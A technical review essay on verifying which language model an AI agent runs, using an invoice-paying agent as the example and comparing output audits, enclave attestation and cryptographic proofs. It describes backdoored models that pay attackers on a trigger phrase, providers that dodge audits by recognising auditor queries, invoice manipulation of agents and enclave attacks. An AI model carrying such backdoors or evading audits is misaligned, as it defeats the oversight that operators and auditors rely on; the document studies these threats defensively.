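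The Authority Protocol does better in this case because a changed account requires human approval. The manager would see the new number and could phone the supplier. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that an authorized person can still be deceived into approving a fraudulent invoice. If that happened, the money would go to the criminal's account, because the hash ensures only that the payment matches what she approved.

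Zhou and Zhang agree with Surapani and colleagues that text can influence an agent without carrying authority. They add that an organisation may trust some sources on a particular point, such as a directory that identifies the right recipient. In the example, the firm's own books, not the invoice, can determine where the supplier's money goes. Comparing the payment's account number with the one from `lookup_supplier` would stop the fraud, unless an agent with `update_supplier` had already changed the books.

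## Checking which model ran from its outputs

Even if the invoice agent compares every account number with the firm's books, it relies on its model for judgments that are harder to check, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate. The firm approved a particular model for this work. Model substitution, which is running a different model from the one declared, can happen without any change to the agent's tools, key or delegation chain.

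The model's name in Zhou's certificate is only a declaration. In one of Zhou's tests, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 but the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. The framework detected the mismatch only because it had accurate information about which model the agent was using. A compromised agent could run another model and sign its output, so a verifier needs evidence of the computation itself. Secure hardware or a cryptographic proof can supply that evidence if the provider sets it up. Without the provider's help, a customer can examine only the model's outputs.

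### Why the model might not be the declared one

The most obvious motive for substituting another model is money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that charges for a model with 405 billion parameters but runs one with 70 billion. A provider can also quantise the declared model, storing its weights with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and slightly changes the outputs. Some providers may not intend to deceive anyone and redirect requests only when the declared model is overloaded.

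Faults can have a similar effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

An attacker could instead fine-tune the declared model to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. For example, the model might handle every invoice correctly except those containing a particular phrase, which it would pay to the attacker. A cheap substitute changes many answers a little, while a backdoor may change very few but do serious harm, so a test that is good at finding one may be useless against the other.

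### Tests that fail when only some requests are diverted

Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting substitution from text alone:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Models usually named their family and developer, but gave their size or quantisation correctly less than 5% of the time |
| Train a classifier to recognise each version's writing | About 50% accuracy in separating quantised models from the originals, which is no better than guessing |
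| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8% |
| Compare responses with those of a local copy, with randomness turned off | No exact matches in 100 queries to commercial services |
| Compare the overall distribution of responses with a local copy's | Worked on some large models if the provider replaced every response, but not if it replaced 20% |

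The classifiers were not useless in general. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% accuracy with the same method when they compared entirely different models.

The last test measures how much two collections of responses differ as a whole, and it has a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the 8-bit version of a large Llama model generated a fifth of the responses, the detection rate also fell to about 5%, so the test flagged the substitution about as often as it would flag an honest provider. A provider could therefore save money by using the 8-bit version for one request in five, with little risk of being caught by this test.

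Benchmark questions are public, so a provider can also recognise an auditor who uses them, and send those questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Cai and colleagues got better evidence from log probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. But many services don't return them, and a provider that wants to avoid an audit can stop returning them.

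Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed an audit that looks like normal traffic. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the service, each of them once.
2. For each prompt, a local copy of the declared model writes 100 responses.
3. The local copy scores every response by how far down its own list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were.
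4. The auditor finds the rank of the service's response among the 100 local ones.

If the service runs the declared model, these ranks should be spread evenly, with about ten of the 100 responses in each tenth of the range. A statistical test then checks whether the ranks are too uneven to be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of diverted requests from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. Their test averaged 0.39 for a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.21 for the test of whole distributions. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, their test averaged 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate. It was much better at finding hidden instructions that the provider had added to make a model ignore its safety training, averaging between 0.86 and 0.90.

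When Zhu and colleagues ran the test on commercial services, it flagged a small Llama model in 96% of trials at one host and 99% at another. This shows that the hosts' responses differed from the local copy's, but not why. In another case, the older test flagged one host's Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each response. When the researchers restored it, the rate fell to 21%.

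### Making sure that honest providers pass

Honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. They may also penalise repeated words or add their own standing instructions, often without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that an audit flag any honest service at most 10% of the time, whatever its settings.

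Their method uses the fact that such settings affect all responses, whereas partial substitution adds a few odd ones. A local copy of the declared model calculates how surprising each response is, based on the probability it would have given to each token:

```
z = (surprise of the response − expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

The auditor then adjusts the assumed temperature until the z scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits with 16 to 19 different settings and chose a number that no setting exceeded more than 5% of the time. For batches of 200 responses, the limit was between 5 and 8.

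On 26 honest commercial services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The detection rates for batches of 200 depended heavily on the substitute:

| Declared model | Substitute | Responses | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another company's service | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
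| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another company's service | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's service | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

When Mei and colleagues calibrated the two earlier statistical tests on the same range of honest settings, the tests detected none of the 10% substitutions on short responses. The audit is a large improvement on them, and it costs less than 16 US cents in requests and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). However, the researchers created the mixed batches themselves, using a local copy for the genuine responses. Results can also be unpredictable. The audit almost never caught the previous Qwen release's long responses from the developer's own service, even with a batch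 of 400.

The range of honest settings also limits what the audit can find. It includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the audit is not designed to catch a provider that quantises the declared model. If the range excludes legitimate settings, the audit can wrongly flag providers that use them. Had it left out the repetition penalties, the audit would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time.

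An audit like this can help a firm find out whether its provider regularly runs something other than the declared model, but it can't show which model handled a particular payment. If a provider diverted one request in a thousand to another model, most batches of 200 would contain no diverted requests. The audit and Zhu and colleagues' test both require a copy of the declared model's weights, so neither works for models that their developers keep private.

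### Why identical settings can give different outputs

In a replay check of a particular request, the verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the new output with the original. The reproducibility field in Zhou's certificate can be "full" (the outputs must be identical), "statistical" (their similarity must reach a threshold) or "none" (no guarantee). The verifier also needs reliable evidence of the original input, such as a hash of it signed by the sender.

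If language models always gave the same output for the same input, this would be easy. Turning off randomness isn't enough, because of the way computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. The result depends on the order:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  →  1000 + 4  →  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010
```

GPUs keep more digits, but the same problem occurs in the millions of sums behind each token. The order of addition can depend on the type of GPU, the software version and how many other users' requests the server is processing at once. In some models, these requests also affect which parts of the network process a token.

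These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then be completely different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and produced 80 different responses.

### Checking the provider's text token by token

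Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by running the declared model on the provider's complete text. At each position, the verifier checks which token the model would have generated after the provider's preceding tokens, so an early difference can't make all the later tokens differ too. This also takes less computing time than generating a new response, because the model can process all the positions at once.

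The method, called Token-DiFR, works even when the provider uses randomness. A model gives each possible next token a score. The sampling software adds random noise to the scores, multiplied by the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. If the verifier knows the seed, it can add exactly the same noise and calculate a gap for each token:

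```
total(token) = model's score for the token + temperature × noise
gap = highest total − total for the provider's token
```

The gap is zero if the verifier and the provider choose the same token. If the verifier's token has a total of 8.33 and the provider's has 8.31, rounding could explain the gap of 0.02. A gap of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with values from honest runs.

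In tests on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched when the model was run as claimed. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still chooses the same token more than 95% of the time. If one call to `draft_payment` is 50 tokens long, the firm might need 100 payments to detect a subtle change, and the result would apply to the whole batch rather than to any one payment.

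A second method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit versions with only two tokens. It requires the provider to send a compressed record of the model's internal activations as it runs. The record shows that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could produce any text it liked and then run the genuine model on it, though this would save it no money.

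Both methods need the model's weights, so customers can't use them on private models, although a developer could use them to check its own servers. To check responses generated with randomness, Token-DiFR also needs the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling software. Without a seed, customers can test only with the temperature at zero, and a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

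### Making outputs exactly repeatable

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, removed the variation instead. Their system fixes the GPU type, driver, software libraries and seed, and its custom code always adds numbers in the same order. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs, 10,000 runs in total, and every output had the same hash as its repeats. The custom code was only 2% to 5% slower than the standard library's version of the same operations.

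When the researchers compared an H100 GPU with an older A100, none of the hashes matched. The verifier therefore needs the same hardware as the provider, and a provider can't change its GPUs without a new set of verifiers. Even a faulty memory chip can cause a mismatch. The researchers found such a fault during testing and now require error-correcting memory.

If rerunning a model reproduces its output exactly, a verifier can check a single short output, such as one call to `draft_payment`. The verifier doesn't need a threshold, and an honest provider always passes unless its equipment fails.

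EigenAI re-runs a request only if somebody challenges it. Providers deposit money in advance and lose some of it if a group of verifiers gets a different output. Let G be what a provider could gain by cheating, S the amount it would lose and π the chance of a challenge. Cheating has a negative expected value if

```
(1 − π) × G − π × S < 0,   so   π > G / (G + S)
```

If a company would gain 5,000 euros by cheating unchallenged and lose 45,000 if challenged, the chance of a challenge must be more than 10% for cheating to lose money on average. This penalty may deter a company that wants to save on computing, but it is a weaker defence against someone who has broken into the company's servers and doesn't care about its deposit.

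For the invoice agent, a simpler arrangement would be to re-run every request that leads to a payment before the bank executes the payment. This would double the computation for those requests, and it would require a model with public weights and a provider that offers exact repeatability. It would not stop the fraud with tiny print on an invoice, because the declared model would make the same mistake on the second run.

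### How well nine commercial models repeat themselves

Most commercial services don't offer exact repeats. Zhou measured how much their outputs vary by sending 100 prompts to nine models, ten times each, with the temperature at zero. The main measure was character match, the share of positions at which two outputs have the same character:

```
character match = positions with the same character / length of the longer output
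```

| Model | Average match between its own outputs |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Across 15,120 comparisons, the average match was 0.538 between outputs from the same model and 0.114 between outputs from different providers' models. Zhou reports 5,400 requests, but nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would make 9,000, so part of the description must be wrong.

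Zhou cites Karvonen and colleagues as showing that regenerated outputs are more than 98% identical. That figure comes from checking the provider's text token by token, whereas Zhou's models wrote each response from the beginning. This difference explains much of the gap between 98% and Zhou's average match of 0.538. Comparing outputs character by character also exaggerates small changes. If one output begins with "Please" and the other doesn't, every later character shifts position and few will match.

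Some of the variation may come from differences between hosts rather than from the models. Zhou reached the models through OpenRouter, which can offer the same open model from many hosts, and this could partly explain the low scores of DeepSeek and Kimi. Zhou also had to assume that each host was running the model it named.

The invoice agent's model is particularly hard to identify from its outputs, because its tool calls are short and structured, and two competent models may produce almost the same call. Outputs from the same model matched 12.2 times as well as outputs from different models on mathematics prompts, but only 2.6 times as well on prompts for JSON, a common format for structured data.

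### Detecting models with a backdoor

Zhou also tested replay checks on deliberately altered versions of three open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning gave each model three kinds of backdoor, triggered by a keyword, a particular meaning or a combination of conditions. Zhou compared each altered model with its original, using between 10 and 200 prompts and several ways of choosing them.

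Across 357 configurations, the checks detected the altered model at least 90% of the time. With only 10 prompts, the average detection rate was 99.1%. The fine-tuning had also changed the models' ordinary answers, so the checks didn't need to find the trigger. Outputs from the original and altered models had an average match of 0.057, lower than the 0.114 between different companies' models in the other study.

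This suggests the backdoors were crude. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would train the altered model to closely copy the original's ordinary answers. Zhou lists such methods as an open problem. The results also omit the false-alarm rate for unaltered models. If an original often failed a comparison with itself, a 99% detection rate would mean much less.

### What a series of passed checks proves

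Zhou derives a limit on how different a model can be if it has passed every check. Let p be the share of prompts on which the substitute's output would fail. If the verifier chooses n prompts at random, the chance that all of them pass is

```
(1 − p)^n
```

When p is large, this chance is tiny, so a perfect record is evidence that p is small. The verifier chooses an acceptable risk α of being wrong, such as 1%, and finds the value of p at which a perfect record would have exactly that probability:

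```
(1 − p)^n = α,   so   p = 1 − α^(1/n)
```

Zhou calls the resulting limit ε, so that ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n). At 99% confidence, α is 0.01:

```
n = 50:    1 − 0.01^(1/50)  = 1 − 0.9120 = 0.088
n = 200:   1 − 0.01^(1/200) = 1 − 0.9772 = 0.023
```

After the model passes 200 checks with no failures, the firm can be 99% confident that it would fail on at most 2.3% of similar prompts. If the agent handles 10,000 invoices a year, that still allows up to about 230 failures.

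The mathematics is correct, but it limits how often a model differs, not how much harm it does. Suppose a backdoor reacts to one prompt in 100,000. The chance that 200 random checks all miss it is

```
(1 − 0.00001)^200 = 0.998
```

or 99.8%. The firm would need about 460,000 random checks for a 99% chance of finding it. Even that assumes the trigger appears in ordinary prompts at all. An attacker could choose a phrase that no real supplier uses and send an invoice containing it only once. The limit also assumes that the model behaves in the same way during checks as in normal use, which isn't true of a provider that can recognise an audit.

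Passing a check can also mean very little. Consider this call:

```
draft_payment(supplier=204, account=NL00BANK0123456789, amount=1840.00)
```

It has 71 characters, 18 of them in the account number. If a substitute model replaced all 18 and changed nothing else, the character match would still be 53/71, or about 0.75. The threshold that best separated models in Zhou's study was 0.146, so this fraudulent payment would pass easily. For prose, Zhou proposes a threshold of 0.10. The average match between different providers' models is 0.114, not well below the threshold as Zhou states, so a typical output from another company's model could pass.

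Raising the threshold would catch more substitutes but fail more honest models. A measure called Youden's J shows how well a threshold balances the two:

```
J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate
```

A perfect test has a J of 1 and a useless one has a J of 0. The best value for character match across all nine models was 0.572, so the miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to at least 0.428 for each comparison. Elsewhere, Zhou estimates that a substitute passes at most about 2% of the time. If both figures are right, an honest model fails about 41% of comparisons, averaged over all the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 would fail far less often, and Kimi K2.5 more often.

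A rule that requires a model to pass every check is unworkable at such rates. With a 41% false-alarm rate, an honest model would pass ten checks in a row only about once in 190 attempts. Even with a 2% rate, an honest model would fail at least one of 50 checks 64% of the time. Zhou also suggests combining four measures of similarity and flagging a prompt if any of them is too low. That would catch more substitutes, but it can only increase false alarms.

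Counting the passes would be better. In 50 checks on different prompts, a genuine model with these average rates would pass about 30 and a complete substitute about one, so the firm could easily tell them apart. But if a provider sent only a tenth of the requests to the substitute, the expected number of passes would fall from 29.6 to 26.7. The genuine model's count typically varies by 3.5 between batches, so the firm probably wouldn't notice.

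## Proving which model ran with secure hardware or cryptographic proofs

Output checks would probably miss a provider that sends one request in ten to another model. A cooperating provider can give customers better evidence by running the model on hardware that signs a report of the software and weights in use, or by computing a mathematical proof that the declared model produced a reply. The hardware report adds little overhead to a request but requires trust in the hardware's manufacturer. The proof doesn't require that trust, but with two systems published in November 2026, producing one took 41 to 95 times as long as running the model.

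### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. If the hardware works as intended, even the computer's owner can't read or alter what is inside. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single process and had little memory. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves protect a whole virtual machine, and recent Nvidia GPUs have a similar mode.

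Attestation is signed evidence of which software or model is running, and remote attestation delivers it to someone elsewhere. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that serves a language model this way. If the invoice agent's model provider offered a similar service, a request could go as follows:

1. The provider starts an enclave from a published image, a file with all the software that serves the model. As the enclave starts, a secure chip hashes the firmware and the image. These hashes are the measurements.
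2. The software in the enclave generates a new key pair. The private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The provider sends in the weights in encrypted form. The software decrypts them and computes their hash.
4. The invoice agent's program sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs a report with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
6. The program checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. It also confirms that the report contains its own random number, that the measurements match the published image, and that the weights have the approved hash.
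7. The program uses the public key in the report to set up an encrypted connection, and only then sends the invoice.

The report might look like this:

```
software:    hashes of the firmware and the image
weights:     hash of the weight files
challenge:   the invoice agent's random number
public key:  the enclave's key for this connection
signature:   made with the chip's secret key
```

Without the challenge, the provider could save a genuine report and present it again after replacing the model. Schnabl and colleagues leave this protection out of their simplified protocol but note that a real service needs it. The public key prevents the provider from forwarding a genuine report from one machine and answering from another, because the second machine couldn't decrypt the invoice.

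The chip measures the image but not the weights, which are loaded later because they are too large to include. The hash of the weights is therefore only as reliable as the software that computes it, so someone has to read that software. It could, for example, forward requests to another model at busy times. Schnabl and colleagues publish their image and build scripts so that anyone can rebuild the image and get the same measurement. If a provider kept its serving software secret, customers could confirm that the software had not changed but could not check what it did.

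### Committing to secret weights

The provider can publish the hash of its weights without disclosing them, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. The firm then knows that today's model is the same file it approved in March, although it has never seen the file. If the provider fine-tunes the model or stores its weights with fewer bits, the hash changes and the agent's program can refuse to send the invoice.

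Adding the hash of the weights to Zhou's certificate, which only names the model, would give a verifier something to compare with the report.

An ordinary hash lets anyone who has a file check whether it is the committed one, so a company that sold a freely available model under its own name could be caught if it committed to the original file.

Legitimate changes to the model file also make verification harder. A provider might have a compressed 4-bit version of its model evaluated because that version fits into an enclave, but serve the full version to customers. The two files have unrelated hashes. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by compressing the model inside an enclave, which then signs a statement that the file with the second hash is a compressed copy of the file with the first.

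### Cost and availability

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead on one Nvidia H100 GPU with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters:

| | With TEE | Without TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token, 1 request | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% |
| Delay before the first token, 64 requests at once | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 99 | 117 | 15% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 943 | 971 | 3% |

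The last row matters most to providers, because they serve many customers at once and charge by the token. These measurements date from early 2025 and cover a small model. Later that year, Schnabl and colleagues noted that the protected mode did not work across several GPUs, so models too large for one GPU could not use it.

Their own prototype was much more expensive because AWS Nitro Enclaves ran the model on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at 5.80 dollars per 100,000 tokens, while an unprotected GPU produced 202 tokens per second at 0.12 dollars. These prices give a ratio of about 48. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The protection itself caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens per second without it.

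Attested inference is still unusual. According to Zhou, most commercial model services lack the necessary hardware, and Cai and colleagues think the main barrier is whether providers will adopt it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Schnabl and colleagues cite as a comparable system, lets outsiders inspect the software behind Apple's own AI features. A firm that chose a well-known commercial model for its invoice agent would probably have to do without attestation or switch to an open model on a rented GPU that supports it.

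### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways into enclaves. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns secrets from information that encryption doesn't hide, such as timing or patterns of memory use. In other attacks, the host computer interferes with the enclave while it runs. Schnabl and colleagues also cite work from 2025 on memory aliasing, in which two addresses that the processor treats as separate refer to the same physical memory. An attacker who controls one address can tamper with protected data at the other.

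An attacker who reads the enclave's memory could obtain the weights or the firm's invoices. Obtaining the chip's signing key would be worse for a customer, because the attacker could then sign reports about software that never ran.

If new firmware or software fixes a weakness, customers can stop accepting the measurements of the old version. Manufacturers also exclude some attacks from what they promise to prevent. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's declared threat model for the H100 leaves out sophisticated physical attacks.

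This exclusion matters because the customer is worried about the provider, and a provider with its own data centre has physical access to the machines. Attestation is more convincing when the provider rents its hardware from a cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat. AWS both designs the Nitro system and operates the computers, so customers have to trust it in both roles.

A provider could run the model on enclaves from several manufacturers and let each customer choose which report to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that the weights would then be only as safe as the weakest enclave.

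### Tying a safety evaluation to one model

A developer can publish a good safety score for one model and serve another. Outsiders have trouble checking the score because the developer won't share the weights, and the auditor won't share its test questions in case the developer trains the model on them.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, both parties encrypt their material and send it to the same enclave. The enclave runs the auditor's test in a sandbox, where neither the test program nor the model can interfere with the measurements, and releases only the overall result. It then signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, the test program and its questions. The statement goes into a public log.

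When a customer connects later, a new enclave fetches this statement from the log. It hashes the weights that the provider loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the statement. Each reply comes with a signed report that ties together the score and the hashes of the model, the prompt and the reply. If the invoice agent made a strange payment, the firm could show an auditor that the evaluated model wrote that exact call.

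Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in the enclave on 500 prompts each for general knowledge, summarising and toxicity. It answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU. It gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit version. The gap in accuracy shows a weakness in evaluating a compressed copy, because the enclave can certify that the copy came from the full model but not that the two behave alike.

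The design also protects against honest mistakes, which are probably more common than fraud. For example, someone might deploy the wrong version or mix up two sets of results.

### The part of an agent that BAID proves

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, which applies such proofs to an agent's program. BAID uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that the program turned certain inputs into a certain output. The proof keeps private inputs secret.

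The agent's identifier in BAID combines a commitment to the program's code, a hash of its security configuration, the identity of its user and a name. A blockchain stores the identifier. When the agent meets another party, it has to prove that:

- the face in front of the camera matches the registered user's;
- the agent's configuration has the registered hash;
- at each step of the task, the committed program processed its inputs correctly and continued from the previous step.

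A proof of a calculation doesn't show where the inputs came from. Anyone who controlled the computer and had a copy of the user's stored face data could submit that data as the camera image. Lin and colleagues address the same problem for data from the internet. Their program checks a recording of the encrypted connection to prove that a reply came from a particular server.

BAID treats the language model the same way. The agent sends its prompt to a company such as OpenAI, and the proof establishes that the answer came from that company's server. The proof does not cover the model's own computation. If the invoice agent used BAID and its provider switched to a cheaper model, every proof would still be valid.

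Zhou says BAID proves a model's entire computation and needs about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, but Lin and colleagues report no such proof. On an Apple M1 computer, their prototype took 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 seconds for the configuration and 38 to 40 seconds for each of three steps of a task. Running the program without a proof took less than 20 milliseconds each time. Checking a proof took between 14 and 93 milliseconds.

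These delays would be acceptable for a payment that can wait a minute. The bank would then know that nobody had altered the invoice agent's program, even if a thief had stolen its signing key. Zhou's comparison lists BAID as also preventing model substitution, but BAID's design doesn't support this.

### Proofs of a model's computation

To prove which model ran, the proof has to cover the model's own arithmetic. This is possible because a random test can expose a wrong calculation without repeating it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

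```
A × (B × r) = C × r
```

If A and B each have 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes 50 million. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2 billion, a wrong C passes with probability at most about one in 2 billion.

Proof systems for language models extend this idea to the whole computation. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to them too. It then uses random numbers to combine millions of small equations into a few that the verifier can check. It computes these numbers from a hash of everything it has already committed to, so it can't choose convenient ones. The verifier can check the reply without having the weights.

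In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) explains why cryptographic proofs are difficult for large models. A proof needs exact whole numbers, but models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits vary between machines. Proofs also use arithmetic modulo a prime, which creates opportunities to cheat. Modulo 11, for example, 4 + 9 equals 2, so a provider could claim that the sum is 2 unless the system keeps every value small enough to prevent this. The record of intermediate values is also very large, at about 600 billion numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens.

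Sable handles these problems by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic and processing it one layer at a time. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, it proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof covers the entire reply, including where it stops and any random choices made from a seed the customer helped set.

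The proof applies to the whole-number version, so the provider would have to serve that version. It chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On broad tests of knowledge and arithmetic, the whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that keeps the model's weights secret. Its intended uses include detecting a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. Solberg reports that FlashProve proved about 111 tokens per second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype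 for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.

Neither system would suit the invoice agent in every respect:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved at once | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 19 MB |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |
| Tokens checked per proof | The whole reply | One by default |
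| Detects a reply that someone cut short | Yes | No |

FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but this check is looser than confirming that each token was the model's first choice. By default, a 50-token call to `draft_payment` would need 50 proofs. Each proof takes about nine seconds for a full window of 1,024 tokens, so all 50 would take nearly eight minutes of GPU time.

With Sable, a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove. If the invoice agent processed 10,000 invoices a year, each with one such request, the proofs would cost 640 dollars a year, and the bank would need about 19 seconds on one processor core to check each proof. That is affordable for payments, but Sable is only suitable for open models. Solberg calculates that its proofs would leak a model's secret weights after about 20,000 requests, and a busy provider could produce that many proofs in a day.

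Other published figures vary widely with the hardware, the settings and the length of the text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds proving times of 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token among published systems, and slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* ran a version of zkLLM on different hardware and estimated 25 minutes for a 32-layer model. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the DeepProve system took 104 seconds on ordinary processors for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, with only 16 tokens of text. *NanoZK* (2026) shrinks the proof for each part of a layer to less than 4 kilobytes, but its proving time rises with the size of the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others.

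Checking only part of the inference takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. This could suit a customer who mainly wants to deter cheating, because a provider that computed only part of the network correctly would risk being caught on each request.

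### A smaller proof that two outputs match

Zhou proposes a much smaller proof that makes the replay check private. It shows an auditor that the original and repeated outputs agree closely enough, without revealing either output or the prompt. For outputs of 1,024 characters, the proof takes 174 milliseconds to produce and 1.3 milliseconds to check.

The proof is fast because it covers only the character comparison, which takes 19,238 equations. Zhou estimates that a proof covering a whole model would take about 10 billion.

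However, Zhou acknowledges that the proof doesn't establish where the second text came from. In the published design, the auditor's check includes the required similarity but no hash of either text, so if the invoice agent produced the proof itself, it could enter the same text twice and get a perfect match. An independent service therefore has to do the second run, and the auditor has to trust it. The service could sign hashes of the two texts, and the proof could confirm that it used those texts, but the auditor would still rely on the service to run the right model.

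Zhou also restricts each proof to one named auditor so that a dishonest agent can't search for a lenient auditor. As a result, the firm couldn't use a proof made for its auditor to convince its bank.

Zhou reports that this proof is 690 times as fast as BAID's, but that ratio relies on the 120-second figure, which doesn't appear in Lin and colleagues' paper. Even with a correct figure, the comparison would be of little use, because Zhou's proof shows that two texts match, while BAID's shows that a model ran.

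### Testing the governance trilemma

Zhou argues that no agent system with a fixed amount of computing power can maximise capability, performance and security together, and calls this the governance trilemma. Performance here means the share of computing power that goes to useful work:

```
performance = work on the task / (work on the task + work on checking)
```

Under Zhou's limit, an agent with unrestricted tools can be fully verified only if its performance is at most 1/2, or 1/(k+1) if k verifiers each repeat the work. With restricted tools, a verifier can look up the correct results in a table prepared in advance, and performance approaches 1. If an agent with unrestricted tools spends most of its computing power on the task, some misbehaviour will therefore go unnoticed.

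A verifier who receives a proof can check a calculation without repeating it, contrary to the first part's claim that repetition is the only general way to check. The matrix test needs less than a thousandth of the multiplications in the ordinary calculation. Sable's check takes 19 seconds on one processor core, which is also far less work than running the model. For comparison, four cores in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave would have needed 37 minutes to generate 4,096 tokens with a model a quarter of the size, although checking existing text is faster than generating it.

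If the provider's work counts too, current proofs fall far below Zhou's limit of 1/2. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the task, so only 2.0% to 2.4% of the computing goes to useful work. Repeating the calculation takes less computing than proving it unless about 40 or more parties want to check the same reply. They can all use one proof, but each repetition takes as much computing as the original. A proof is also useful to a single verifier who isn't allowed to have the weights.

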